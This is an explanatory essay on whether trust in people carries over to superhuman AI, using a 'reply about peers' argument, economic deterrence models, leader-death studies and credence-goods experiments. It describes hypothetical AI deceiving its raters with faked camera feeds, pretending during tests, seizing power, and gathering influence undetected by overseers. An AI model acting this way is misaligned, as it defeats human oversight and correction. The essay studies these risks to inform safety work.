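# Capability gaps and whether trust in people carries over to superhuman AI

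## Why people are trusted without guarantees, and what the reply about peers claims

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems act as their developers and users intend. Much of it concerns future superhuman systems, which would be far better than any person or human institution at the work that matters for overseeing them. Researchers disagree about how much assurance is needed before giving such a system real power. Some ask for something close to a guarantee that the system will behave acceptably whatever its motives turn out to be. Their critics answer that nobody has ever had such a guarantee about a human being, yet people still run hospitals, companies and armies.

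The usual reply to the critics is that trust between people is backed by checks. Colleagues, auditors, courts and voters watch those who hold power and can stop them, because they are about as able as the people they watch. A superhuman system would create a capability gap, a difference in relevant ability between whoever does the work and the overseer who judges and corrects it. If the reply is right, people's long history of trusting one another without proof gives little reason to trust such a system in the same way.

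### A test that no employee would pass

Paul Christiano (2021), in *My research methodology*, set out one of the clearest versions of the strict standard. He calls an AI "egregiously misaligned" if it strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it, and he looks for training methods for which nobody can tell a plausible story of how they would produce such a system. He alternates between proposing an algorithm and inventing a way for it to fail, and he starts over if he finds even one coherent story of failure.

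Christiano's simplest example is a system that learns to predict what a set of cameras will show after a given series of actions. People rate the predicted videos, and the system searches for plans whose videos they would rate highly. In his failure story, the system comes to understand the world better than its raters do. It finds plans that gather influence in ways no rater could notice, then uses that influence to make the cameras show false scenes that the raters will like. Christiano does not know whether or when this would happen, but he rejects the method because nothing he knows about the world rules it out.

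Buck Shlegeris (2021) gives the main reason for being so strict in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*. He imagines ten smart people searching a hostile AI's proposed actions for hidden traps, and he expects the AI to come up with something bad that all ten miss. Even if only a tiny share of possible actions would be disastrous, that is no reassurance if a capable searcher is looking for them.

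Critics reply that this standard would condemn everybody. An employer who assumed that every applicant for a bookkeeping job was an embezzler of unlimited skill would never hire one, and the same assumption would rule out every doctor and government minister. *Why humans can't trust humans*, a 2023 blog post, makes this point by parodying an article on why humans can't trust AI. It applies the article's complaints to people: their inner workings are impenetrable, nobody can fully explain or predict them, and raising them to behave as expected is hard. In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Quintin Pope (2023) instead disputes the comparison with computer security that Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of worst-case thinking, uses to support the strict standard. Pope argues that computer systems face attackers, while a model in training does not face an adversary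 to the same extent, even though some of its later users may be hostile.

### The reply in five steps

According to the reply about peers, the critics' observation is true but doesn't support their case. A peer here is someone able enough in the relevant work to understand, judge and resist the person they trust.

1. People give other people power without proof that they will use it well.
2. This is reasonable because peers can monitor, check and overrule the person who holds the power.
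3. Peers can do these things only if their ability roughly matches that person's.
4. The overseers of a superhuman system would not roughly match it.
5. So the grounds for trusting people do not carry over to a superhuman system.

The closest thing to a full published version of this reply is *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026). It describes the mechanisms that keep human authority within limits, which include transparency that an oversight body can actually evaluate, independent checks, correction backed by credible consequences, and overlapping institutions that prevent any one of them from dominating. The paper finds that these mechanisms sustain governance while the difference in ability stays bounded. It then imagines a superintelligent authority that a constitution confines to a narrow job, such as verifying compliance with a treaty, and its central question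 is whether anyone could keep so much more capable a system confined to that job. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) makes the stronger claim that no human institution could reliably control superintelligence at all, but the reply requires only that the particular protections that make trust in people reasonable would be lost.

The reply depends mostly on its second step, that trust in people is reasonable because they check one another, which is easy to overlook because it sounds like common sense. *Is hallucination really why AI cannot be trusted?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends a version of this step, arguing that people cannot see one another's intentions and that trust is possible because the group notices deviation and pushes back. But someone could agree that people check one another and still deny that this is why trust is reasonable. Perhaps most people would behave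 decently with nobody watching, from character or habit, and the checks deal with a minority. The obvious place to look for evidence is the history of rulers whom nobody could remove. If most people would behave decently unwatched, a capability gap would remove less of the basis for trust than the reply supposes, and trust in an AI system would depend on whether it had motives like those of a decent person. That would still be hard to establish, because people judge character partly from signs such as a liar's nervousness, and a system that has learned to please human raters may give all the right signs for other reasons.

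### Monitoring, checking and overruling

Overseers can lose one of the three protections while keeping the other two. Monitoring means seeing what somebody does, as when a café owner goes through her staff's till record. Checking means judging whether the work is right, as when a second engineer recalculates the load on a beam before the builders pour the concrete. Overruling means stopping or reversing the action, as when a head teacher learns of an unfair exclusion and lets the pupil back in.

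A client who hires a translator to work into a language she cannot read can still monitor every hour of the work and overrule the translator by ending the contract whenever she likes. She cannot check the translation herself, but she can pay a second translator to do it. Peers in general check each other's work in this way.

A broker whose trading program sends orders within milliseconds has the opposite problem. The log records every trade, and any colleague can use it to identify the mistakes, but only after the money is lost.

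The kind of capability gap determines which protection fails first. A gap in skill mainly affects checking. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Evan Hubinger, 2025), an essay he adapted from a document for colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, describes the difficulty as the loss of ground truth. Developers can find faults and train them away as long as a person can read the record of what a system did and judge whether it was acceptable. They can no longer do this once the system's actions are too complicated for the reader to understand or its faults are too subtle to notice.

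The volume of a model's work is a separate problem from its difficulty. In late 2025 Hubinger thought that people could still understand what current models did by reviewing it directly. Some records had become so long that reviewers benefited from a model's help, but only because of the amount of work involved, and they could still understand each part. An overseer with too much to review can hire more readers or inspect a random sample, but hiring more readers of the same ability may not help much if none of them can understand the material.

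A speed gap mainly threatens people's ability to overrule a decision, as with the broker, because a correct verdict can come too late to stop the action. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith groups several gaps together when he calls humans "slow, and scarce, and (relative to advanced AIs) dumb." These gaps need separate treatment because a system could be no smarter than its overseers and still act faster than they can respond.

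A manager may see exactly what a subordinate is doing, know that it is wrong and have full authority to stop it, yet let the subordinate persuade her not to. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the hope that humanity will pass a series of checkpoints at which it can still step in. The paper finds this hope unconvincing for any checkpoint after a superintelligence exists, since such a system could shape public opinion, make money on financial markets and prepare in advance for attempts to shut it down. Because the argument assumes a hypothetical system with very great powers, it cannot show how capable a system must be before people start to lose the ability to overrule it. The argument also does not apply to earlier checkpoints, where people can decide not to build the system or not to connect it to anything that matters.

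The last kind of gap has no close human parallel. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that a developer can copy a trained system any number of times, and that one platform can deal with billions of people. A dishonest clerk works among colleagues who mostly do not share his plans, but ten thousand copies of one system could share the same flaw, and if they held every job in the office, no independent colleagues would remain. The same paper describes using other AI agents to monitor the first ones as promising, which would also address the problems of scale and speed, but warns that the monitors are open to the same risks.

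### Judging work one could not have done

The third step of the reply, that peers need roughly equal ability, is too strong, because checking an answer can be far easier than producing one. Most people would need a while to find two whole numbers above one that multiply to 8,051, but they could confirm on paper in under a minute that 83 and 97 do. Complexity theorists have proved much more striking results about how weak a verifier can be. There are also milder, everyday cases. For example, a diner who can't cook can still tell that a soup has too much salt.

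An overseer needs enough ability to check the work, which may be much less than the ability to do it. How much less depends on the work. If somebody points to the faulty line in a large program, a competent reader can often confirm the fault quickly. Showing that the program contains no faulty lines may take as much skill as writing it, and an author who wanted to hide something would be relying on that difficulty. Advice whose results appear only years later may have no quick test. Carlsmith expects trouble evaluating AI-produced research even from systems that are not working against anybody.

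A check can be easy and still test the wrong thing. In Christiano's camera story, raters have the easy task of watching a video and saying whether they like what they see. They judge the video accurately, but it doesn't show what really happened.

Scalable oversight methods are meant to let a weaker overseer judge the work of a stronger system, and most try to widen the gap between the ability to check work and the ability to produce it. Some give the human evaluator AI assistants that point out consequences of a plan which the human missed. Christiano describes how these methods could fail too. A system might form its picture of the world through an enormous search over possible models that nobody can divide into pieces small enough for the assistants. That picture would contain facts about events the cameras don't show, and neither the assistants nor the human could access them. Developers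 who refused to rely on such a search would fall behind competitors who did, while those who relied on it could again judge outcomes only by what the cameras show.

### When misconduct pays

Oversight also works by prevention, because people who expect to lose by misconduct have a reason to behave. Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, gave economics its standard account of this. A person commits an offence, on Becker's assumption, if its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. He writes the expected utility as

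EU = p·U(Y − f) + (1 − p)·U(Y),

where p is the probability of conviction, Y the income from the offence, f the punishment in money terms, and U the function that turns money into utility. For someone indifferent to risk, with nothing better to do, this reduces to a comparison of Y with p times f.

Becker's single probability covers everything between the act and the punishment. Where the offender may be abler than the authorities it helps to split it in two, because noticing misconduct and managing to act on it are different achievements. Misconduct then fails to pay when

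G < d × r × L,

where G is the gain, d the chance that the overseer detects the misconduct, r the chance that the overseer succeeds in overruling it once detected, and L the loss the offender then suffers.

In an invented example, an agent can gain 1.0 million by cheating but stands to lose 2.0 million if the overseer detects the cheating and overrules it. Once the overseer has detected cheating, it succeeds in overruling the agent nine times out of ten. If the chance of detection is 0.6, the expected loss is 0.6 × 0.9 × 2.0 million, or 1.08 million, which exceeds the gain, so cheating is not worthwhile. If the detection chance falls to 0.3, the expected loss drops to 0.54 million and cheating becomes worthwhile, even though the agent's character and the penalties have not changed. The break-even point is a detection chance of about 0.56, and an overseer who slips from just above it to just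 below might not notice any difference.

In these calculations, as in Becker's formula, the agent keeps its gain even when caught. In other versions, such as one in an encyclopedia article on the economics of crime at FindLaw, the agent loses the gain on conviction. The break-even detection chance in the example then falls to about 0.37. Cheating is still worthwhile for the agent at a detection chance of 0.3 and still not at 0.6, but an overseer who can undo the misconduct as well as punish it can deter it with a noticeably lower chance of detection.

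Heavier penalties can make up for weaker detection, up to a point. Becker shows that for offenders who are indifferent to risk, a proportional rise in the punishment can exactly offset a fall in the probability of conviction. At a detection chance of 0.3, the loss in the example would have to rise from 2.0 to about 3.7 million, and at 0.01 to about 111 million. But because the terms multiply, the expected loss is zero if the overseer has no chance of overruling the agent, however large the penalty and even if detection is perfect. Penalties also presuppose that the agent has something to lose that it cares about. That is a safe assumption about most employees, but somebody would have to establish it for an AI system.

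The condition covers only calculated misconduct. An honest agent may refrain from cheating even when it would benefit from it. Becker allows for this in his full model with another variable that includes a person's willingness to break the law, which education might reduce. A well-meaning agent can also do great harm by mistake. Deterrence doesn't prevent mistakes, though monitoring and checking can still catch them.

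### What the reply does not establish

If all the premises hold, one familiar reason for trust does not apply to superhuman systems. This doesn't mean that only a worst-case guarantee could replace it, though people on both sides often argue as if it did. Passengers rely on evidence about aircraft wings, even though they cannot overrule a wing and have no proof that it will hold.

Shlegeris distinguishes a misaligned AI from the training process that produces it. The AI may search for gaps in its overseers' defences, so a defence that blocks most of its options may achieve very little. The training process is not searching for ways to hurt anyone. If it could in principle produce a dangerous system, the risk depends on how often it would. In his illustration, if half of the systems a process could produce were aligned, the odds of survival would be even. Those odds are terrible, but evidence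 and better training methods can change the frequency of dangerous systems without anyone proving that such a system is impossible.

At best, Christiano expects convincing arguments for safety, rather than a literal proof, and some years in which people look for a plausible failure story without finding one. In 2021 he put the chance of finding a strategy that looks good by this measure at 25–50%, and he thought there was perhaps an even chance that no large theoretical insight was coming and that only empirical work would matter. He assumes the worst case largely as a way of doing research, because he can think of a failure story faster than he can measure how a method behaves. Shlegeris compares this to cryptographers assuming an eavesdropper on every line, since a scheme that survives that assumption also works on lines without one. Critics are right that no minister would pass Christiano's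 test, but he designed it for algorithms on paper. Some work in this tradition does not aim at the worst case. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, describes a method that estimates a small neural network's average output from its weights. The method uses less computation than running the network on random samples, and its error bound holds only on average.

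In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith argues more directly that a system can be good enough without meeting the worst-case standard. He notes that image classifiers make mistakes on doctored pictures that would fool no human, but that this does not show they are too unreliable. He thinks it plausible that more powerful systems with strange, inhuman motives could behave as well as today's systems, or better.

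A capability gap can also make the evidence that an overseer relies on less trustworthy. An overseer learns most from a record of good behaviour when the system could not have staged it, and Hubinger reports that models are already getting better at recognising tests. He is hopeful partly because of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model as it works. He argues that a more capable model can pretend more convincingly in a test, but that it is less clear that it can avoid thinking about the pretence.

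## Rulers nobody can overrule: do checks or character make people safe?

If people are safe to trust mainly because others can check them, they should become more dangerous when nobody can. Hobbes, Hume and Madison had views on this before anyone could test it. Economists have since measured how much difference a single ruler makes when there are few checks, although their results are better evidence of what rulers achieve than of why they act.

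### Hobbes, Hume and Madison

Thomas Hobbes starts his account of politics in *Leviathan* (1651) from the claim that people are roughly equal. He writes that "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", either by plotting in secret or by joining with others who face the same danger. He thinks people are even more equal in mental ability.

Hobbes argues that people who can all kill one another are afraid, and that frightened people attack first. His remedy is a sovereign whom the subjects have no right to depose. He therefore supports the idea that human beings are close in ability, but gives little support to the idea that this closeness makes trust reasonable.

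David Hume comes nearer to the reply about peers in his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He imagines rational creatures who live among us but are so weak in body and mind that they are "incapable of all resistance" and can never make us feel their resentment. He thinks we would be bound "by the laws of humanity to give gentle usage to these creatures", but that we would owe them no justice and they could hold no property against us. If people were the weaker creatures and a superhuman system were in our place, Hume's conclusion would be very nearly the same as the reply's.

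Hume's passage also contains the opposing view. He does not expect kindness to depend on equality in the way that justice does, so the weak creatures can still rely on the good character of the strong. But his own example is not encouraging, because he writes that their superiority over the Indians tempted Europeans to throw off "all restraints of justice, and even of humanity".

In *Federalist* 51 (1788), James Madison defends the proposed constitution of the United States. "If men were angels, no government would be necessary", he writes, and since they are not, "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." Each branch of government should have means of defence "commensurate to the danger of attack", so the checker must be roughly as strong as the checked. But in *Federalist* 55 Madison adds that people also have qualities that justify "a certain portion of esteem and confidence", and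 that republican government needs those qualities more than any other kind does. He wanted checks because he could not count on character in every case, but he still relied on it a good deal.

### What happened to growth when leaders died

To find out how much the person in charge matters, Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, studied leaders who died in office from illness or accident. The timing of such deaths usually has nothing to do with the economy. Other changes of leader are less informative, since voters and plotters often remove leaders because the economy is doing badly. Comparing dictatorships with democracies can't show how much the leader matters, because the countries differ in many other ways.

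They compiled a list of 1,108 national leaders in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000. It contained 77 such deaths, and 57 of them had enough economic data to use. For each death, they compared average annual growth in the five years before and the five years after, leaving out the year of the death.

Growth jumps about anyway, so they needed to know whether it changed more around these deaths than it normally would. Their statistic, J, should be about 1 if leaders make no difference. It came out at 1.312, which means that the variance of the changes was 31 per cent larger than usual. If successive leaders are unrelated in quality, the effect of one standard deviation of leader quality is

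θ = σ × √((J − 1) / T),

where σ is the normal variation in a country's annual growth, about 6 percentage points, and T is the five years on each side. This gives about 1.5 percentage points of growth a year. One standard deviation is roughly the distance between an average leader and one who is better than five out of six.

For the 29 leaders whom Jones and Olken classed as autocrats, J was 1.621 and the effect on growth was 2.1 percentage points a year, enough to make a country more than a fifth richer after a decade. For 22 democratic leaders, J was 1.000, so their deaths had no detectable effect. Among the autocrats, the effect was very strong in nine regimes without political parties and undetectable in fifteen regimes with them.

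China's economy grew by 1.7 per cent a year under Mao and 5.9 per cent afterwards. Mozambique's shrank by 7.7 per cent a year under Samora Machel, who nationalised all private land, and grew by 2.4 per cent a year after he died in a plane crash in 1986. But across all 57 deaths the average change in growth was almost exactly zero, because growth fell after some deaths about as much as it rose after others. The study therefore shows that growth depends much more on who the leader is when that leader is unconstrained, but not that unconstrained leaders are usually bad for growth. Jones and Olken point out that democratic institutions might have stopped Machel, but might also have stopped Lee Kuan Yew in Singapore or Deng Xiaoping in China.

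European monarchs show a similar pattern over a much longer period. In *History's Masters*, Ottinger and Voigtländer use the fact that kings inherited their thrones regardless of ability, and that centuries of marriage between relatives made some less able than others more or less by chance. NBER's *Do Leaders Matter?* (2021), a summary of an earlier version, gives the sample as 331 monarchs in 13 states between 990 and 1800. Abler monarchs had more successful states where their power was largely unconstrained, but ability did not affect the state's performance where a parliament checked the monarch.

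### What the deaths cannot show

The 2005 study has few cases, especially once Jones and Olken divide them up. It includes only 22 deaths of leaders in democracies, so it could easily miss a modest effect there. Even for all 57 leaders together, one of the two main statistical tests falls just short of significance at the usual 5 per cent level, though the other is comfortably significant.

Checks are only one difference between democracies and autocracies. Democracies also choose their leaders differently and can remove bad ones more easily, and Jones and Olken say they cannot cleanly separate these explanations. Their method also detects no effect when successive leaders are alike, even if each of them matters a great deal. So if elections tend to produce one sensible moderate after another, the democratic result could come partly from who gets elected, which would support the view that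 character makes people safe.

Growth also doesn't reveal motives, since a ruler who collectivises farms out of sincere conviction may leave the same figures as one who loots the treasury. The study contains one indirect test of whether power corrupts. If power corrupted leaders gradually, and that hurt the economy, growth should have recovered most after the longest reigns. But the length of a leader's time in office didn't predict the change in growth at all. This is weak evidence that character survives power, because a ruler can become much crueller without slowing the economy.

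The autocrats could also still be overruled. Of the 1,184 departures from office in the data, 222 were depositions and 28 were assassinations. An autocrat with no parliament still needs guards who obey him, and the guards are about as clever as he is. Hobbes's kind of equality held throughout, so the study covers only rulers with weaker checks and provides no evidence about rulers with none.

This evidence supports a more modest version of the premise, that checks make it matter less who holds power. That is still a strong reason to want checks on an AI system whose motives nobody knows, though it would be weaker if somebody could establish that the motives were good.

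### Does human decency need a balance of power?

The rival view is that people could trust a system with good enough motives even if they couldn't check it. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Steven Byrnes considers whether decent people stay decent when nobody can hold them to account. He studies a hypothetical future AI that would learn roughly as the human brain does, and asks what would happen if its builders gave it something like human social instincts.

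Byrnes concentrates on two of these instincts. The first makes people feel good when those they care about feel good. On its own, this instinct would be dangerous in a very powerful system, which might keep everybody permanently drugged and blissful. The second makes people feel good when those they admire think well of them, and it grows into pride in being an honest or helpful person. Byrnes thinks the second instinct restrains the first.

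He worries that it may work only among equals. When he is tempted to lie, he says, he imagines being caught and feeling ashamed. A system far more capable than the people around it could think of lies that nobody would ever discover, so imagining being caught would do less to deter it. Fear of being caught is also no substitute for decency, because a system that behaved well only from fear would misbehave once it had a plan that could not fail, much as the deterrence condition predicts.

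Byrnes presents the question as a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist. The optimist notices that the thought of being caught lying bothers him even when the other person wouldn't mind the lie, but openly annoying people by disagreeing with them hardly bothers him when he is sure he is right. So he is protecting his idea of himself as honest, which doesn't require anyone to be watching. People also try to live up to Jesus or a cartoon character, even though neither will catch them falling short.

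The pessimist replies that pride of this kind has to be renewed by real encounters, because people start to behave strangely or badly when they are isolated or have unchecked power over others. The optimist answers with Lee Kuan Yew, who had great power for thirty years and, in Byrnes's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. One example doesn't prove much, and counterexamples are easy to find. Jones and Olken's list also includes Sekou Toure of Guinea, whose rule they describe as one of paranoia and violent purges.

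Byrnes concludes that some good motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but that they do not appear automatically and it matters how a system acquires them. A system that learns to win a particular person's approval will probably learn to seem honest before it learns to be honest, because the approval depends on seeming honest. He has more hope for a system that hates being confused, loves working things out, and comes to take pride in telling people the truth. He explains his own scruples about honesty the same way.

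The argument is interesting, but it depends largely on one man's introspection and his unfinished account of how social instincts work in the brain. He calls a system of this kind his favourite plan, but he also expects it to fail. One difficulty is deciding how long its builders should keep correcting its sense of right and wrong. If they never stop, a very capable system will eventually reach situations where their feedback no longer matches what they meant. If they do stop, its understanding of the world will keep changing until the old lessons no longer mean what they did. People may stay decent partly because other people keep correcting them, and it is not obvious what could do the same for a system that has become more capable than the people correcting it.

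### How good would the motives have to be?

Byrnes is looking for something close to human virtue. Carlsmith argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that less might be enough, depending on what people want the system to do. He contrasts a "sovereign" AI, which would shape the future as it saw fit and accept no correction, with one that follows instructions and turns down opportunities to seize power. The sovereign's goals might have to be exactly right, because small errors in them could become disastrous if a very powerful system pursued those goals as hard as it could. The other AI mainly has to recognise that certain actions are off limits, and he expects this to leave more room for error.

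He illustrates the point with an AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that happened to produce the same behaviour in training. The second AI might still be safe. Two honest people can disagree about what honesty requires in a bizarre hypothetical and still agree in every case either will ever meet. The AI's safety depends on whether honesty and schmonesty lead to different behaviour in the situations it actually faces, and whether it does anything catastrophic when they do.

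In Carlsmith's account, whether an AI tries to seize power depends on how much it wants the power, how content it is without it, how reluctant it is to use the necessary means, and how much it fears the consequences of failing. Checks work mainly through the fear of failing, so once an AI can expect to succeed, safety depends on the other three factors, where its character matters.

A wider capability gap also makes an AI's scruples less reliable. An AI that refuses to lie may look for a way to take control without lying, and a more capable AI will find more such ways. Its developers could forbid more things, but Carlsmith doubts that a list of prohibitions could ever be complete. They could also strengthen each scruple, but an AI with an overwhelming aversion to saying anything false might be too cautious to be useful. So defenders of the rival view can't assume that good motives protect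 people equally well however wide the gap is.

One reader, commenting on the essay, objects that scruples go deep in people because they are part of how people see themselves, whereas developers who train an AI to achieve results might produce scruples that are only an outer shell around its real aims. Carlsmith's optimism about strange motives rests partly on how well present systems behave in situations they were not trained on. This is real evidence, but most of it comes from situations in which the systems had no serious chance of taking control. Voters have a similar problem with a candidate who has never held office, though they at least know how thousands of other people have behaved in power.

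Carlsmith doesn't recommend trusting motives alone across a large capability gap. For systems of intermediate ability, he wants to combine good motives with limits on what the systems can do, then use their work to find safer methods. He thinks relying on the good motives of smarter-than-human systems with strange drives might work but would be extremely dangerous. He is also uncertain about the balance of power. Many people feel that slightly wrong values would do less harm in a world where several powerful actors restrain one another, but he has not yet seen a strong explanation of why.

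### A superintelligent ruler and six conditions

In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (April 2026), Tony Rost sets aside the problem of motives by assuming that his superintelligent authority at least tries to do its limited job. He then judges it by six conditions, which he draws mostly from political theory and illustrates with existing institutions.

| Condition | What it requires | Existing example | Verdict on the superintelligent authority |
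|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can assess the reasons for its decisions | Risk scores in criminal sentencing | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Accountability | It explains itself and faces consequences | Central banks | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | The Roman dictatorship | Depends on technical progress, though this is disputed |
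| Non-domination | People can contest its decisions, so it cannot interfere with them at will | The European Commission | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | It acts only where lower levels of government cannot do so effectively | National parliaments' objections to EU laws | Structural failure that better design might fix |
| Resilience | Society can cope if it fails | Financial regulation after 2008 | Structural failure that better design might fix |

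Rost calls a failure structural if it would remain however engineers built the system. Some of these failures have little to do with whether the authority would do any harm. The condition of non-domination comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that people are unfree if someone could interfere with them at will, even if that person never does. Even a perfectly kind superintelligence would therefore fail this condition. This is a serious objection to giving it power, but the objection is about freedom, and someone could accept it while believing that the system would treat everyone well. Accountability and corrigibility are the conditions closest to checking and overruling, and they are the two that Rost thinks technical progress might allow a system to meet.

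Rost's claim that checks which work independently under a small capability gap fail together under a large one is more useful to the reply about peers. His main example is the central bank. A bank can be secretive about its reasoning and still have to answer to legislators, who can replace its governor. If one form of accountability is weak, the others can make up for it. Rost argues that they all depend on the overseer being able to judge the bank's performance independently, and that overseers would lose this ability with a superintelligent agent. He extends the point to legitimacy and non-domination, which also require people to understand what the authority is doing. In his account, three of the six conditions, corrigibility, subsidiarity and resilience, each fail for different reasons.

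If he is right, the loss could be much larger than it looks. Suppose three checks each miss one serious abuse in ten. If they fail independently, all three miss the same abuse only once in a thousand cases. But if the overseers can't follow what the agent is doing in one case in twenty, and every check fails in those cases, all three will miss the same abuse about once in twenty cases. Each check could still miss exactly one abuse in ten overall, so examining the checks one at a time wouldn't reveal the difference.

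Rost's argument makes this a reasonable worry but doesn't show that it is true. One problem is that he calls a gap "radical" when overseers can no longer judge the agent well enough to keep the usual mechanisms working. Those mechanisms therefore fail at a radical gap by definition, and the definition doesn't indicate how capable a system would have to be to create one. Rost answers a related charge, that his conditions were bound to produce a negative verdict, by pointing out that they give mixed results for existing institutions. This shows that the verdict isn't always negative, but it doesn't answer the charge for a ruler he has defined as beyond the understanding of the people who must judge it.

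The evidence that the checks are independent when the capability gap is small is also thin. Rost illustrates each of the six conditions with a different institution, so he never examines whether a weakness in one spreads to the others within a single institution. His example of resilience suggests that weaknesses do spread. Before the 2008 financial crisis, weak supervision, low capital requirements and the lack of anyone watching the whole system made one another worse, even though regulators and bankers had similar ability.

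Checks that depend on the same ability can also require different amounts of it. Legislators can read the inflation figures and dismiss a central bank governor without understanding the bank's economic models, so overseers may still be able to dismiss an agent long after they can no longer follow its explanations. They can do so as long as they can see some result that the agent cannot fake. Rost fears that a superintelligent agent would learn to shape whatever measures people used to judge it. That is easy to imagine if the measure is a broad index of national welfare, but harder if the agent's job is to verify a disarmament treaty and inspectors can count the missiles themselves.

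## Patients, passengers and repair customers: trusting experts one cannot judge

After an operation, a patient often can't tell whether she needed it or whether the surgeon did it well. She has less to go on than the legislators who oversee a central bank, who can at least read the inflation figures. Yet people trust doctors, mechanics and lawyers every day without being able to judge their work. This looks like a counterexample to the third step of the reply about peers, that trust needs rough equality of ability.

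### How sellers can cheat

Economists call a service of this kind a credence good, a term that Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced in 1973. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) defines it as a good whose buyers can see how well off it leaves them but can't judge whether they received the type or quality they needed. Sometimes they can't even tell which type they received. Most purchases are easier to judge. A shopper can inspect a coat before buying it and taste a wine afterwards, but a driver who has paid for new brakes doesn't know whether the old ones would have lasted another year, or whether the garage replaced them at all.

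The seller of a credence good usually diagnoses the problem as well as fixing it, and so can cheat in three ways. Overtreatment means doing more than the customer needs, such as replacing parts that still work. Undertreatment means doing too little to solve the problem. Overcharging means billing for work that the seller didn't do. Customers notice undertreatment fairly quickly if their car still won't start, but those who have paid for an unnecessary repair are satisfied because the car works.

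### Taxis, computers and teeth

A dishonest mechanic is hard to tell from an overcautious or incompetent one. Taxi rides largely avoid this problem, because an unnecessary detour benefits only the driver. Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues (2013), in *What Drives Taxi Drivers*, therefore studied taxis in Athens, where national rules fix the fares. Undercover passengers in groups of three left the same taxi stand for the same destination a minute or two apart, each carrying a GPS logger to record the route. One gave only the destination, in Greek. Another also spoke Greek but said he didn't know the city. The third said the same thing in English, suggesting he didn't know the Greek fare rules either.

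The passengers took 348 rides on 16 routes. *Don't get taken for a ride* (Balafoutas, 2013) reports that drivers hardly ever took the apparent locals on detours, while detours for the apparent out-of-town Greeks and foreigners were about twice as long on average. About one foreigner in five paid more than the correct fare for the distance, compared with about one in twenty of the Greek speakers. Drivers took Greeks from out of town the long way round but mostly billed them correctly, so they seem to have cheated on whatever the passenger couldn't check.

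Most drivers were honest even with foreigners, but the experiment can't show whether this was because of their character or fear of a complaint. Some of its smaller findings were less stable than the main one. In 2011, Balafoutas and colleagues reported that passengers who seemed rich fared worse, but the published paper, which had twice as many rides, found no clear effect of income.

Cheating also depends on whether the customer has a reason to check. *Second-Degree Moral Hazard in a Real-World Credence Goods Market*, by Balafoutas, Kerschbamer and Sutter, tested this in Athens taxis. According to Quartz's *Don’t ask for a receipt*, the researchers took 400 rides and always said that they didn't know the city. On half of the rides they also asked for a receipt and said their employer would reimburse them. On those rides they were 17 per cent more likely to be overcharged, and the fares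 were 7 per cent higher. The drivers added false surcharges instead of taking longer routes. Passengers who mentioned reimbursement seemed as ignorant of the city as the others, but less likely to mind being overcharged.

Rudolf Kerschbamer, Daniel Neururer and Matthias Sutter found a much larger effect in computer repair. As Boing Boing's *Electronics repair shops overbill for labor when the customer has insurance* (2016) describes, they planted the same faulty memory module in identical computers and sent undercover customers with them to 61 Austrian repair shops. Half of the customers said they had insurance for the repair. Uninsured customers paid about 70 euros on average, and insured customers paid over 80 per cent more. The shops mainly replaced parts unnecessarily and billed for too much working time. It would hardly be worthwhile for an insurer to hire a technician to inspect every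 machine when the bill is only 130 euros.

Dentistry is closer to the surgeon's case, because the patient depends on a professional's judgement about his own body. Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2017), in *Health Services as Credence Goods*, sent one young man with the same X-ray to 180 randomly chosen dentists in the canton of Zurich. His main problem was slight decay confined to the enamel, which Swiss guidelines say a dentist should not fill. Four other dentists had examined him independently, and all agreed that he needed no treatment and that the diagnosis was easy.

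Fifty of the 180 dentists, or 28 per cent, recommended fillings. They proposed between one and six each, and named 13 different teeth in total. The average estimate for the unnecessary work was 535 Swiss francs, about $550. Dentists who could offer an earlier appointment were more likely to recommend fillings, by more than a percentage point for each day earlier.

Gottschalk and colleagues infer from this that dentists with empty appointment slots try to fill them. That is plausible, but incompetent dentists may also attract fewer patients, and the range of teeth that dentists proposed to treat suggests poor diagnosis as well as greed. The study also covers only one patient with one condition, and it couldn't measure undertreatment because that would have meant leaving someone with a real illness untreated.

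### Which safeguards worked in the laboratory

Field experiments can vary only one or two safeguards at a time. Dulleck and colleagues tested four of them in every combination, using a trading game with 936 students. The students played in groups of four sellers and four customers for 16 rounds. Each customer had a problem that was equally likely to need a cheap treatment or an expensive one, and only the seller learned which. The cheap treatment cost the seller 2 points and the expensive one 6, and a cure was worth 10 points to the customer.

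Sellers most often charged 6 points for the cheap treatment, which cost them 2 to provide, and 8 for the expensive one, which cost them 6. At those prices, an honest seller earned 2 points from a customer who needed the expensive treatment. If she gave him the cheap treatment but charged him for the expensive one, she earned 6 points, while he lost 8 and wasn't cured.

Liability meant the seller had to provide a treatment that would work. Verifiability meant she could charge only for the treatment she had provided. Reputation meant customers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before, and competition meant they could choose among the four sellers after seeing their prices. The table shows Dulleck and colleagues' main results.

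| Safeguards | Customers who traded | Undertreated, among those needing the expensive treatment | Overcharged, among those needing the cheap treatment | Share of possible gains achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 53% | 88% | 18% |
| Reputation | 63% | 56% | 62% | 27% |
| Competition | 73% | 73% | 79% | 13% |
| Reputation and competition | 85% | 64% | 62% | 14% |
| Verifiability | 50% | 60% | Impossible | 16% |
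| Liability | 82% | Impossible | 75% | 84% |
| Liability and verifiability | 82% | Impossible | Impossible | 81% |

Of the four safeguards, only liability made the market work well by itself. Reputation reduced overcharging when no others were in place. Competition lowered prices by about two points and attracted more customers, but it had no clear effect on undertreatment.

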